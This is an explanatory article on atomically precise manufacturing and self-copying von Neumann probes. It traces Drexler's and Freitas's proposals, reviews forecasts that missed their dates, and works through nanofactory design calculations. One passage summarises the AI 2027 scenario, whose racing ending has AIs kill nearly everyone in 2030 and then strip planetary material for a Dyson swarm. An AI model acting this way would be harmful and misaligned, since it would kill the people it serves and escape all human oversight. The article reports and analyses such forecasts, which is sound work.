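# Atomically precise manufacturing and von Neumann probes, and whether superintelligence would bring them quickly

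## What the two technologies are and why forecasts link them to superintelligence

Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) is a proposed way of making things in which machines guide reactive molecules to chosen sites, so that the product's atoms sit where the design specifies. A von Neumann probe is a proposed spacecraft that travels to another planetary system and builds copies of itself from local material. Nobody has built either one. They appear together in many forecasts about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task, including research and engineering. The forecasters expect such a system to finish the remaining research quickly, and they expect the machines to then multiply by copying themselves.

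### Placing molecules instead of mixing them

Chemists usually make a molecule by mixing ingredients in a liquid and relying on heat. The molecules collide at every angle, and some of the collisions have the right orientation and enough energy to form the wanted bond. In *Molecular engineering* (1981), K. Eric Drexler, then an engineer at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, proposed using molecular machines instead. He pointed out that such a machine could hold the reacting parts in place and select one bond in a large molecule by its position alone.

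He later illustrated the difference with a rounded, lumpy molecule that has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface, exactly one of which a chemist wants to replace. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because the reagent is about equally likely to react with many of those atoms. A machine that grips the molecule and presses the reagent against one spot can replace only the chosen atom. Engineers call this mechanosynthesis, which means making or breaking a chosen chemical bond by mechanically positioning the reacting parts. The reaction is still chemical, and the machine usually handles small molecules or groups of atoms. Drexler has described the popular phrase "atom by atom" as technically inaccurate, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that interviewed him and several other researchers about the field.

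MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* explains that the positioning arm must be very stiff to stay still while heat shakes every atom in it. Diamond is the stiffest known material, so most APM designs use diamondoid, a family of stiff, densely bonded solids resembling diamond.

Chip-making falls short of this kind of control for another reason. Engineers project patterns of light onto silicon to guide where they add or remove material. They can control very well where a wire goes, but not where each atom in it goes. In 1981 Drexler wrote that the industry handled "statistical populations of atoms", and that the graininess of matter would cause more irregularities as devices shrank. Chips have shrunk a great deal since, but their makers still mostly handle atoms in bulk.

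In a talk to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman suggested using remote-controlled hands at quarter scale to build quarter-scale tools and another set of hands a quarter of that size, with ten copies of everything at each stage. He imagined ending up with a billion tiny factories, and calculated that a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. He saw nothing in the principles of physics against arranging individual atoms, but placed it "in the great future". He also joked that by the time his devices worked, chemists would have learned to synthesise absolutely anything, which would make the devices useless.

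Drexler's 1981 paper proposed building up from molecules instead of down from larger machines. Cells already contain machines with atomically exact parts. The ribosome, for instance, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids into a protein in the order given. It can only add to the end of a chain, and the chains fold into soft, wet structures, but it is a working, programmable machine. Engineers could therefore start by learning to design proteins. Protein machines would build a second generation of tougher machines, which would build a very wide range of products.

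Drexler argued that anyone who denied this had to hold that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that nobody can make complex machines from proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. The first position weakened early, because by 1988 chemists had designed a small protein, alpha-4, from first principles. The third objection has not been settled. Richard Jones, a physicist who has followed the field closely, told Open Philanthropy that he doubted anyone could get from soft molecular machines to hard ones.

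### From the assembler to the nanofactory

*Engines of Creation*, Drexler's popular 1986 book, called the second-generation machine an assembler. It would be a box of about a million atoms supporting a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A molecular tape would carry its instructions, and conveyors would bring fuel and reactive molecules. The arm would add pieces to a workpiece about a million times a second, in virtually any stable pattern. An assembler could also build another assembler.

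Drexler put a number on the copying. He estimated that a complete self-copying system, with its tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and then assumed a billion to be safe. At a million atoms a second, such a system finishes a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. If only the original works, there are 36 copies after ten hours. If every copy also makes copies, the total after a time t is

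N = 2^(t/T)

where T is the doubling time, the time a productive system needs to make as much capacity as it already has. Ten hours is 36 doublings, and the total is over 68 billion. In less than a day the copies would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, though Drexler added that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before. Nearly everything here depends on T. A system that doubled once a year would need 36 years for the growth that the imagined assembler manages in ten hours.

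Free-floating copiers also gave rise to the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny self-replicating machines consume the Earth's resources to copy themselves. Later proposals replace them with nanofactories, which are fixed, desktop-sized factories holding vast numbers of molecular machines, none of which replicates in the open. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, an advocate's account, traces this change from the assembler of 1986, through the detailed calculations in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), to a 2004 paper in which Drexler and Chris Phoenix favoured desktop factories over microscopic replicators.

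The claim about products became more modest too. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that APM does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, and that he regards his analysis of small mobile assemblers as less certain than his analysis of APM. A critic's good objection to a machine that can make anything may therefore not apply to a factory that makes a limited range of stiff parts. Doubling was still possible under the new design because one nanofactory could make another, and the forecasts depend more on that than on the tiny robots.

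### A spacecraft that copies itself

The mathematician John von Neumann outlined the principles of self-reproducing machines around 1951. His theory was general, and others later applied it to spacecraft. In 1953 Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA, and biologists then found that cells copy themselves according to von Neumann's principles. Drexler took this as proof that machines can copy themselves, much as birds had shown that flight is possible.

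Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give an example of a von Neumann probe that needs no molecular machinery. It is a large spaceship carrying human couples, life support, databases and a factory, and it qualifies because it can produce a new crew and build a new ship. It would also weigh thousands of tons and have many social problems, and they prefer something small and automatic. They use "replicator" for the part that does the copying and "probe" for the whole object that leaves the launch site, including rockets.

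A single launch could in principle be enough to reach every star in the Milky Way, because the probes copy themselves. The galaxy has about 250 billion stars, and without copying, a civilisation would have to build and launch a ship for each. If every probe that arrives somewhere produces two more, 38 doublings give more probes than there are stars. Travel time limits how fast they spread, because each new probe has to fly to its own star before it can start building. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate of 50 million to one billion years for colonising the galactic disk with relatively slow ships, which is short compared with the galaxy's age of some 10 billion years but still a long time. Since even a superintelligence could not send a probe across the galaxy faster than light, a forecast that probes would come soon after superintelligence can only be about building and launching the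 first ones.

A probe does not strictly require APM. In 1986 Drexler also discussed "clanking" replicators, made of ordinary factory equipment, and expected them to be possible but bulky. Such a system has to make every kind of part it contains, including computer chips, and chip-making equipment is enormous. A molecular replicator builds with atoms, which come ready-made and identical. The two technologies are discussed together largely because APM would offer a way to shrink the probe. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, by analogy with acorns and other natural self-copiers, but also consider 500 tons as an upper limit.

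### The argument in steps

Written out, the case for expecting both technologies soon after superintelligence goes like this:

1. Physics permits the machine. No known law forbids a nanofactory or a self-copying probe, and living cells already do something similar.
2. What is missing is research and design. The raw materials are common and the energy is available, but nobody yet knows exactly what to build or in what order.
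3. A superintelligence would do that research and design far faster than people can.
4. Once one self-copying machine works, it spreads exponentially, and a single prototype becomes an industry or a fleet.

Design calculations, and the objections chemists and physicists have made to them, bear on step 1. Step 2 is a claim about the cause of the delay, and laboratory experiments test it. If experimenters know exactly which structure they want and still cannot make it, something besides design is missing. Work with proteins and DNA, which is where Drexler recommended starting, also tests step 2.

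Step 3 depends on how far computation can replace experiment, since a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a chemist still has to wait for any measurement whose result it cannot calculate. The evidence on step 4 comes from prototypes of self-copying factories, economic models, and the history of industrial growth. For probes, it also includes calculations of how they would spread and the fact that astronomers have not seen any. The record of past predictions shows how accurately people have dated the whole sequence.

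The expectation of sudden change in these forecasts predates the current interest in superintelligence. Drexler expected engineers to design products on computers before any assembler existed to build them. He called this design-ahead, and thought years of such work might turn into hardware very abruptly once the first assembler ran. A superintelligence could take over the engineers' role and would produce more designs sooner, but someone would still have to build the first assembler with older tools.

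### Permitted, designed, built, deployed

To judge the steps, it helps to separate four claims: that physics permits the machine, that someone could design it, that someone could build a first one, and that its owners could deploy it at scale within years. Support for an earlier claim does not count as support for a later one.

Drexler's favourite precedent, Leonardo da Vinci, shows that a sound design can come centuries before anyone can build it. Leonardo designed good ball bearings, but they weren't used until some three hundred years later because nobody in his time could make parts that were precise, hard and strong enough. His flying machines failed at the design stage. Birds proved that physics permits flight, but without a science of aerodynamics he could not design a machine that worked. Drexler tells the story to show that good engineering foresight is possible, and the bearings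 support him on that.

A forecaster can answer that those three centuries were slow because people were slow. Drexler adds that makers of metal machines had to improve their accuracy tool by tool, whereas atoms are already perfect and only need to be assembled. This argument has some force, but it applies fully only once someone can assemble them. Probably the most important disagreement behind the forecast is how much of the delay in such cases came from thinking and how much from using each generation of tools to make the next.

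The case that von Neumann probes are physically possible is stronger than the case for APM. It is hard to deny that physics permits some kind of probe, since a crewed ship with a factory on board would count as one. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation of APM's feasibility, although most of the people it interviewed found some form of APM plausible in principle.

Much of the case for the first two claims comes from exploratory engineering, the analysis of machines that known physics permits but present tools cannot build. The analyst assumes a clumsy version of a future machine, rounds every doubtful figure in the unfavourable direction and checks whether the machine still works. Drexler, for example, assumed a billion atoms where he expected fewer than 150 million. These wide margins make exact figures unnecessary, just as the designer of a suspension bridge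 does not need to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would snap it, as long as the first is safely below the second. A successful analysis shows that at least this much is possible, but it does not show when the machine could be built and may not show how.

Armstrong and Sandberg, who use the method themselves, write that it is "the easy part" to see that designs for nanotechnological devices are possible under current physics, and that estimating when, how and if anyone could build them is far more subtle. To go further, they assume that humans will in the long run be able to do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. On that basis they treat self-replicators and artificial intelligence as plausibly available "over the next few millennia". Under these assumptions, the scale of a task is no longer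 an obstacle, even for taking a planet apart.

Those assumptions are fair for asking why we see no signs of alien civilizations, but they are much less useful for forecasting the first decade after superintelligence. Full automation is a large part of what the forecaster has to establish, and a horizon of millennia is compatible with almost any date.

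## What forecasters have predicted, and how the older predictions turned out

Other people have predicted much nearer dates than a few millennia, though most of them attached a condition. Drexler and the futurist Ray Kurzweil gave a time without conditions, and that time has mostly passed. Robert Freitas, who drew up the most detailed plan for a nanofactory, said how many years it would take if someone paid for it. Predictions in books and scenarios about superintelligence count time only from when superintelligence exists, so nobody can check them yet.

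### Dates without conditions

Readers usually cite Drexler's *Engines of Creation* for a forecast of molecular assemblers in about thirty years, or around 2016. He argued that protein machines offered a route to assemblers, and that companies and governments would keep going because whoever stopped would fall behind. As of 2026, no one has built an assembler.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted molecular assembly in the 2020s. He reasoned that computing power was growing exponentially and that the smallest parts of machines were shrinking at a steady rate, which would bring them to molecular size at about that time. The weakness of this argument is that parts can shrink without anyone learning to place individual atoms, as has happened in chip-making. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicted nanorobots that connect brains to computers in the 2030s. The two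 books don't describe exactly the same machine, but the predicted date became about ten years later in the nineteen years between them.

Mihail Roco, then the senior adviser for nanotechnology at the US National Science Foundation, made similar forecasts in 2006. He wrote that the field would expand after 2015–2020 to include "molecular nanosystems", in which single molecules serve as devices, and later that year he said that artificial organs and nanorobotic systems would probably take 10 to 30 years. Both remarks appear in *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose group of researchers that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle organised. The group itself guessed that complex medical nanorobots might be possible "perhaps by the 2020s".

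Whether these forecasts failed depends a little on how the technology is defined. Ribosomes, which are billions of years old, would meet a loose definition because they are molecular machines that join small molecules into exact products. But Drexler and Kurzweil meant machinery that works fast, makes a wide range of products cheaply and can make more of itself. Nobody has built even a slow and expensive version of that, so Drexler's date was wrong on any reasonable reading. Kurzweil and the Nanofactory Collaboration have until the end of 2029, but they will almost certainly miss because no prototype exists as of late 2026. Roco's forecast has held up best, partly because it was vague. Its longer range runs to 2036, and a generous judge could give him some credit already because laboratories have made simple devices out of DNA.

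Ted Waitt, whose foundation helped pay for a technology roadmap in the mid-2000s, remarked that the promise of nanotechnology "has continued to be twenty years away for the past twenty years", according to the Foresight Institute's *Roadmap background*. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson guessed that something similar to APM would take much longer, roughly 100 to 300 years. Open Philanthropy found little consensus on when anyone might develop APM, or whether anyone ever would.

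### Sixteen years and $900 million

Freitas's estimate is more useful than a bare date because he broke it into stages. In an interview with the Lifeboat Foundation from about 2007, he described an ideal research effort that would cost $1–5 million a year for five years, $20–50 million a year for the next six, and then about $100 million a year. It would produce a simple working desktop nanofactory in year 16, at a total cost of about $900 million. (The stages he listed add up to $625–825 million.) If funding had started at once, year 16 would have fallen around 2023.

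He admitted that it was perhaps unrealistic to assume completely focused funding. Without proper focus, he said, the project could easily take twice as long and cost ten times more, or worse.

The plan included an early test, due by the end of year five. Researchers would place carbon at chosen positions on a diamond surface using a scanning probe, an instrument whose very sharp tip can image and move single atoms. For about $5 million, they would be able to build very simple structures of carbon and hydrogen, "probably not terribly reliably, at first". Freitas expected this demonstration to attract the much larger sums needed for the later stages.

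He and Merkle wrote a full research proposal in 2008 but released it only in 2025, as Report 58 of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a small Californian research organisation. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists it with two companion surveys of the tools and probe tips the first experiments would need, which date from 2009 and 2010 and were also released in 2025. The public therefore couldn't read the full plan for most of the period in which a funder might have followed it.

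Meanwhile, around 2011, Freitas told the Guardian that nanofactories would require a 20-year effort and about $1 billion, in comments that appear in the Foresight Institute's *Advanced nanofactories in twenty years?*. In the four years since the earlier estimate, the expected completion date had moved from about 2023 to about 2031.

Freitas told the Lifeboat Foundation that he was very sceptical of a claim by another advocate, Chris Phoenix, that engineers could probably scale up from self-copying assemblers to a full nanofactory within months or even weeks. A nanofactory might contain a trillion units, and its designers would have to route feedstock, energy and information among them, reject bad parts, and keep production going when individual lines failed. A single assembler needs none of this, so the engineers would have to design, prototype, test and rework all of it separately. Freitas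 expected early nanofactories to be primitive, unreliable and expensive, and to improve slowly over "perhaps one or two decades".

The best-known claim about the technology's speed is that mature nanotechnology could reproduce the entire capital stock of the United States, every building, road and vehicle, in a week. Freitas and the nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall reached this estimate independently. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* puts that stock at roughly $80 trillion, which implies an annual output of about four quadrillion dollars, some 160 times the present figure. The estimate is compatible with forecasts of decades of development, because it assumes a mature industry that people would take those decades to build. A forecaster who goes straight from the first nanofactory to the one-week rebuild needs a reason for thinking that a superintelligence would skip them.

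### Why the dates passed

Advocates' most common explanation is a lack of money, and the figures partly support it. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued the time and equipment its participants contributed at about $0.2 million a year in 2001–07 and $0.8 million a year in 2008–10. That comes to less than $4 million over ten years, while the plan called for at least $5 million over the first five. Freitas's schedule depended on funding that his group never received, so strictly speaking it did not fail.

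However, some money did arrive, and the result suggests that the problem was also harder than the planners thought. The Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis for atomically precise nanotechnology to be explored experimentally* reports that Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, won £1.53 million (about $3 million) in 2008 for five years of experiments on diamond. Freitas and Merkle had already worked out 65 reaction sequences on computers for him to draw on. By Moriarty's account, his group gave up on diamond after about ten months and switched to silicon. The bare diamond surface is so hard to image that only one group had ever managed it, and without an image the experimenters cannot tell whether the carbon landed. More money would have paid for more attempts, but the calculations of how carbon would bond had not revealed the imaging problem.

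A longer and better-funded attempt began in 2009, when a secretive start-up called Nanofactory Inc. set out to build diamondoid structures directly. It became CBN Nano Technologies, part of a Canadian banknote printer that wanted documents nobody could forge. Wang, in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* (2026), describes a $40 million agreement with the Canadian government around 2019, but also cites a report that puts the company's total funding at about $30.6 million. Wang was an early investor and took some of his background from an AI-generated summary, so his figures are rough. In May 2026 the company's researchers reported placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon, with yields of 84 to 97 percent.

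Freitas had budgeted five years and $5 million for a similar step on diamond. The Canadian team spent more than fifteen years and several times as much money on an easier material. The comparison isn't exact, since most of the public money came late and the team was also developing its own instruments and molecules. Still, the team's work is the best available evidence that the schedule was too short even for people with funding, and that the goal was plausible. Wang estimates that the published work demonstrates or strongly implies 60 to 70 percent of what the roadmap required of its early tools. The missing parts include diamond surfaces and a workstation that combines several tools.

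There is also a political explanation. The United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and most of the money went to new materials, chemistry and electronics. Drexler's supporters complain that mainstream researchers took over the word "nanotechnology" and had good reason to avoid being associated with self-copying machines and grey goo. This probably did discourage people from working on APM.

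But Washington did not reject the idea outright. In 2006 the National Research Council, reviewing the initiative for Congress, concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such manufacturing systems, and it recommended experiments to find out. A year later DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for making nanowires and other tiny structures with probe tips. This was still far from a nanofactory programme. Drexler's timetable arguably assumed that some government would fund an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, but no government did so.

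The early steps towards APM, such as placing a few carbon atoms on a crystal, produce almost nothing that anyone wants to buy, which helps explain both the funding and the politics. Chip-makers could pay for each improvement by selling the previous one, but APM researchers depended on patrons for decades.

All of these explanations are partly right, but difficulty probably matters most, because the work ran far behind schedule even where it was funded. The planners did not expect this. When Richard Jones listed technical obstacles in 2008, Freitas and Merkle (2008) replied in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* that several of them were "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They may turn out to be right, but a solvable problem can still take twenty years, which is too long for a sixteen-year plan.

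### What a missed date can show

Feynman's old calculations were right about the physics but were no use for predicting timing. In 1959 he calculated that all the books in the world, stored at 100 atoms per bit, would fit into a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares praise this estimate in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it with a modern memory card whose storage element is 0.6 millimetres on a side and holds 1/57 as much data, which they consider within three orders of magnitude of his estimate.

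The actual gap is somewhat larger. If the element is a cube, it has about 110 times the volume of Feynman's, so it stores data roughly 6,000 times less densely. He was still right that enormous miniaturisation was possible, and engineers have come a long way towards his limit in more than sixty years. He didn't set a deadline, so his prediction can't be judged on timing.

When a prediction has a deadline, missing it is evidence against feasibility. Suppose someone in 1986 gave APM a 50 percent chance of being feasible and, if it was feasible, a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2016. The chance of seeing no assembler by 2016 was then 75 percent, with 50 points from APM being impossible and 25 from it being possible but late. Since none appeared, the probability that APM is feasible falls from one half to one third. If the same person had been 90 percent sure that a feasible APM would arrive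 by 2016, it would fall to one in eleven.

Most people would doubt the timetable before they doubted the physics, which is reasonable when the timetable was the weaker part of the argument. The missed forecasts are therefore only mild evidence against feasibility, and stronger evidence about schedules. The unconditional forecasts that have come due, or nearly so, have erred towards optimism, and even the funded parts of Freitas's plan ran late. It makes sense to add years to any new schedule that people propose for their own work. These delays all happened to human researchers, so how many years to add if a superintelligence does the research is a separate question.

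### Forecasts that start with superintelligence

Yudkowsky gave the shortest timetable. In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he thought an AI that had worked out how proteins fold might take on the order of a week to reach full molecular nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins that assemble into a simple molecular machine, orders them from commercial laboratories, and finds a person to mix them. That machine takes instructions and builds a better one, and the process repeats for a few generations. In later versions of the scenario, the last generation is made of diamondoid.

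The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014). He also discussed von Neumann probes as something a technologically mature civilisation could send out, but he gave no year for either technology.

Part of Yudkowsky's premise has since come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of most natural proteins well, but no molecular factory followed within a week, or even within several years. This doesn't refute him, because predicting the shape of an existing protein is much easier than designing a new set of proteins that work together as a machine, and AlphaFold isn't the general intelligence he had in mind. It does show that "solving protein folding" was too loose a description of the first obstacle.

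Yudkowsky and Soares give no date in their 2025 supplement. Like Drexler, they point to the machinery of living cells, and they add the example of algae, microscopic factories that run on sunlight and can double in less than a day. Evolution produced these designs by accumulating small accidents, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect a deliberate designer to do much better. They also believe a superintelligence on existing hardware could think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and that waiting for physical tests "probably would not be much hindrance" to it.

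*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, gives dates for two endings. In both, superintelligence arrives by about 2028 and robots multiply quickly. In the ending where AI companies keep racing, the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030. By 2035 they have launched trillions of tons of planetary material and arranged it in rings of satellites around the Sun, the beginning of a Dyson swarm (a very large number of solar collectors orbiting a star). In the ending where the companies slow down, robots are commonplace in 2029, and people start to settle the solar system in 2030.

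The scenario gives dates for both the AI and the machines, so readers can check it year by year. But if superintelligence comes late, they will learn nothing about whether the robots and satellites would have followed as quickly as Kokotajlo and his colleagues imagined.

Experts disagree widely about that earlier date. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, saw a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a median expert date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100.

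Someone can think superintelligence is likely by 2040 and still doubt that nanofactories will exist by then, because APM may not be feasible and a superintelligence may not build it in time. For example, they might see a 70 percent chance of superintelligence by 2040, a 50 percent chance that APM is feasible, and, if both are true, a 50 percent chance that the superintelligence builds it before 2040. Multiplying these gives a 17.5 percent chance of APM by 2040.

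The last of those numbers depends on how much of the work is thinking. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, and a superintelligence does that part s times faster while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If thinking takes up half of Freitas's twenty years, a system that thinks 10,000 times faster would still need ten years to finish the project. It would need two years if thinking takes up 90 percent of the time, and about ten weeks if it takes up 99 percent. It could finish in a week, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, only if everything other than thinking took up less than a tenth of one percent of the original schedule.

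A superintelligence could also choose a route that needs fewer experiments, and the formula leaves that out. It might have foreseen the trouble with imaging diamond and started on silicon, which would have saved Moriarty's group ten months. It would still have had to prepare the silicon, cool the microscope and wait for the images.

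## How a nanofactory would work, according to its design calculations

The nanofactory that Freitas hoped to build in sixteen years exists only as a set of calculations. Most of them go back to Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which starts with the vibrations of single molecules, works up through bearings, gears and motors, and describes a complete factory in chapter 14. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and fit on a desk. It would turn a solution of small organic molecules into a one-kilogram product about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour.

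### From solution to finished product

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes ten stages in which increasingly large machines handle increasingly large parts. A pair of carbon atoms, for example, would enter the first stage as part of a small feedstock molecule.

The factory first has to pick this molecule out of the solution. Drexler's sorting device is a wheel set into a wall, with pockets around its rim that fit the wanted molecule and little else. The wheel turns and carries the molecule through the wall to the clean side, where a rod pushes it out of its pocket. A few wrong molecules will get through any one wheel, so the stream is sorted by several wheels in a row. After the last wheel, the molecules travel in single file, all facing the same way. The space beyond the wall must be free of stray reactive molecules, because one could bond to a tool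 or a half-finished part and ruin it.

The molecule then enters a mill, a system of belts and rollers. One belt carries molecular tools, each designed to hold a reactive group and deliver it to a chosen site. At one station the feedstock molecule bonds to a tool, and at others the mill removes the atoms that the product doesn't need, until the tool holds a bare and very reactive pair of carbon atoms. A second belt carries the workpieces. Where the two belts meet between rollers, the tool presses its carbon pair against the workpiece and new bonds form. The belts then separate and pull the tool away. The carbon stays on the workpiece if it binds more strongly there than to the tool, and the empty tool returns to be reloaded.

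A mill is fast because its parts follow fixed paths. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler imagined parts moving at 10 centimetres a second and spaced a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart, which gives 100 million reactions a second. He then divided by 100 to allow for everything else the factory has to do, leaving a million reactions a second. But each station performs only one operation on one kind of part, so a factory that makes many kinds of parts needs a great many stations.

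The factory would make unusual parts with programmable arms. J. Storrs Hall's *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems* puts Drexler's arm at about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, gripper, working tip and motors. The arm performs about a million operations a second, and in Drexler's description for general readers it adds two atoms at a time.

The mills make blocks 0.1 to 1 micrometre wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre). Manipulator arms then join these into bigger blocks, bigger arms join those, and so on up to the finished product. Engineers in this field call this convergent assembly. Drexler illustrated it with a car. If robots built the car from a thousand parts, smaller robots built each part from a thousand smaller parts, and so on, only ten levels would separate the car from its molecules.

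Merkle proposed a simpler version in which every stage joins eight cubes into one cube twice as wide. Freitas and Merkle count about 30 such stages between a one-nanometre block and a one-metre product, because doubling 30 times multiplies the width by about a billion.

Smaller machines work faster, which keeps the total time for 30 stages short. A machine half as wide moves its parts half as far, so at the same speed it finishes in half the time. Each half-size module can therefore deliver two blocks while the larger module makes one, and four of them are enough to supply the eight blocks the larger module needs. If the last stage takes a time T, the one before it takes T/2, the one before that T/4, and so on, so the whole series takes less than 2T, however many stages there are.

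This argument depends on the modules running at the same speed at every size and on blocks joining reliably when they touch. Nobody has built even two consecutive stages. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, found the book's mathematics good enough "to be interesting" but remained sceptical of convergent assembly for this reason. Rintamaki, a Stanford student who set out to do the relevant experiments himself, worked through the first five chapters in detail and checked only the headline figures from the later ones.

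### Speed, power and heat

On the first page, Drexler claims that a kilogram of product could be made in under 10,000 seconds, or 2.8 hours, and that production systems could double themselves in the same time. His calculation in chapter 14, as Rintamaki reports it, gives a shorter time. A one-kilogram system would make one kilogram of product in about an hour and give off 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat, about as much as an electric room heater.

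This is also surprisingly little heat. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, and 1.1 kilowatts for an hour is about 4 million joules, so the factory can waste only about 8 × 10^-20 joules per atom. This is about one-seventh of the energy in a single bond between two carbon atoms. Freitas and Merkle estimated that a crude assembler that loses all the energy of every bond it makes would use at least fourteen times as much energy per carbon atom. At that rate, the same output would produce more than 15 kilowatts of heat. Drexler's factory therefore needs machinery that moves smoothly enough to slow each reaction down and recover most of the energy it releases, rather than letting the molecules snap together.

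Ordinary mechanisms would use up this allowance almost at once. A ratchet's spring must store at least 100 times the typical thermal energy to keep heat from jostling the ratchet out of position, and the ratchet loses all of that energy at each click. At room temperature the loss is about 4 × 10^-19 joules, which is negligible in an everyday machine but five times the whole allowance for a carbon atom.

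The ratchets would have to be replaced. Phoenix later proposed using a pair of pins that take turns holding a sliding bar, so that the drive can recover the energy it puts in.

Friction could also raise the heat output above the calculated figure. Researchers who studied nanoscale mechanisms after 1992 found more kinds of friction than Drexler had counted, and Rintamaki considers this a bigger worry than quantum effects or thermal vibration. His examples come mainly from Drexler's mechanical computers, which work by sliding rods, and it is unclear how much extra friction there would be in the mills and motors. If the motors and gearboxes are much less efficient than Drexler expected, the factory will have to run slower or carry away more heat.

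Drexler's coolant is a fluid carrying tiny capsules of ice, which absorb heat as they melt. If ice makes up 40 percent of the coolant's volume, each cubic metre absorbs 120 million joules, so removing the factory's 1.1 kilowatts of waste heat takes only about nine millilitres of coolant a second. A factory that wasted ten times as much heat would still be easy to cool, though it would cost more to run.

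In the 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Drexler gave a faster figure, saying that a metre-scale nanofactory could make the parts for another in about 1,000 seconds, "given adequate energy inputs and cooling". At the same energy per kilogram, the factory would produce about 4 kilowatts of heat for every kilogram of its mass.

### Aiming a tool while everything shakes

At room temperature every part of the arm vibrates, but the tool has to hit one site on a surface where the next site is a fraction of a nanometre away. Whether it can do so depends mostly on how stiff the arm is.

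Treat the tip of the tool as if a spring held it over its target. Pushing it sideways by a distance x takes an energy of ½k_s x², where k_s is the stiffness in newtons per metre. Physics gives the average energy that heat puts into such a spring as ½kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Setting the two equal gives the average of x², which is the variance of the tip's position:

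σ² = kT / k_s

For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at 300 kelvin (about room temperature), kT is 4.1 × 10^-21 joules and the variance is 4.1 × 10^-22 square metres. The typical error, σ, is the square root of the variance, 0.02 nanometres. Cooling the arm to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, halves the error to 0.01 nanometres.

Neighbouring sites on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. As a rough test, count an operation as a failure if the tip strays more than half that distance along the line between two sites. With an error of 0.02 nanometres the tip would have to stray by six times its typical error, which is very rare. The chance falls roughly as

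exp(−k_s d² / 2kT)

where d is the half-distance, 0.126 nanometres. Because the stiffness is in the exponent, a modest improvement in the arm makes an enormous difference:

| Stiffness (N/m) | Temperature (K) | Typical error (nm) | Chance of reaching the wrong site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 0.029 | 1 in 85,000 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.020 | 1 in 2 billion |
| 20 | 300 | 0.014 | 1 in 5 × 10^17 |
| 10 | 77 | 0.010 | 1 in 5 × 10^33 |

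This is why Drexler designed his arms to be short and thick. The bending stiffness of a solid rod grows with the fourth power of its thickness and shrinks with the cube of its length. A diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 30 wide has a stiffness of roughly 120 newtons per metre. A working arm would be less stiff because it has joints and is full of machinery, but it could lose much of that stiffness and still be stiff enough.

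The tool itself is harder to stiffen. Everything between the tip and the workpiece bends a little, and the most flexible part largely determines the overall stiffness. Drexler estimated that a long, thin tool for pulling off hydrogen atoms has a sideways stiffness of only about 6 newtons per metre. Mounted on an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tool and arm have a combined stiffness of 3.75, and the chance of reaching the wrong site rises to about 1 in 7,000. Stiffening the arm helps only up to a point, so Drexler suggested bracing the base of the tool.

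The formula already includes all the machine's thermal motion, so gas molecules hitting the machine do not require an extra term. As Drexler explains in a passage quoted in Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a gas molecule at the same temperature as the machine is as likely to take energy from it as to add some.

Larger products require more accurate aim. Drexler's smallest self-contained system, which he called a minimal assembler, would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. Freitas and Merkle report that it could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. At that rate, if each operation places two atoms, about nine in ten copies would contain no error. Drexler expected mature systems to make one error in 10^15 operations. In the rough test above, a total stiffness of 10 is enough for the minimal assembler, and about 17 for the mature system.

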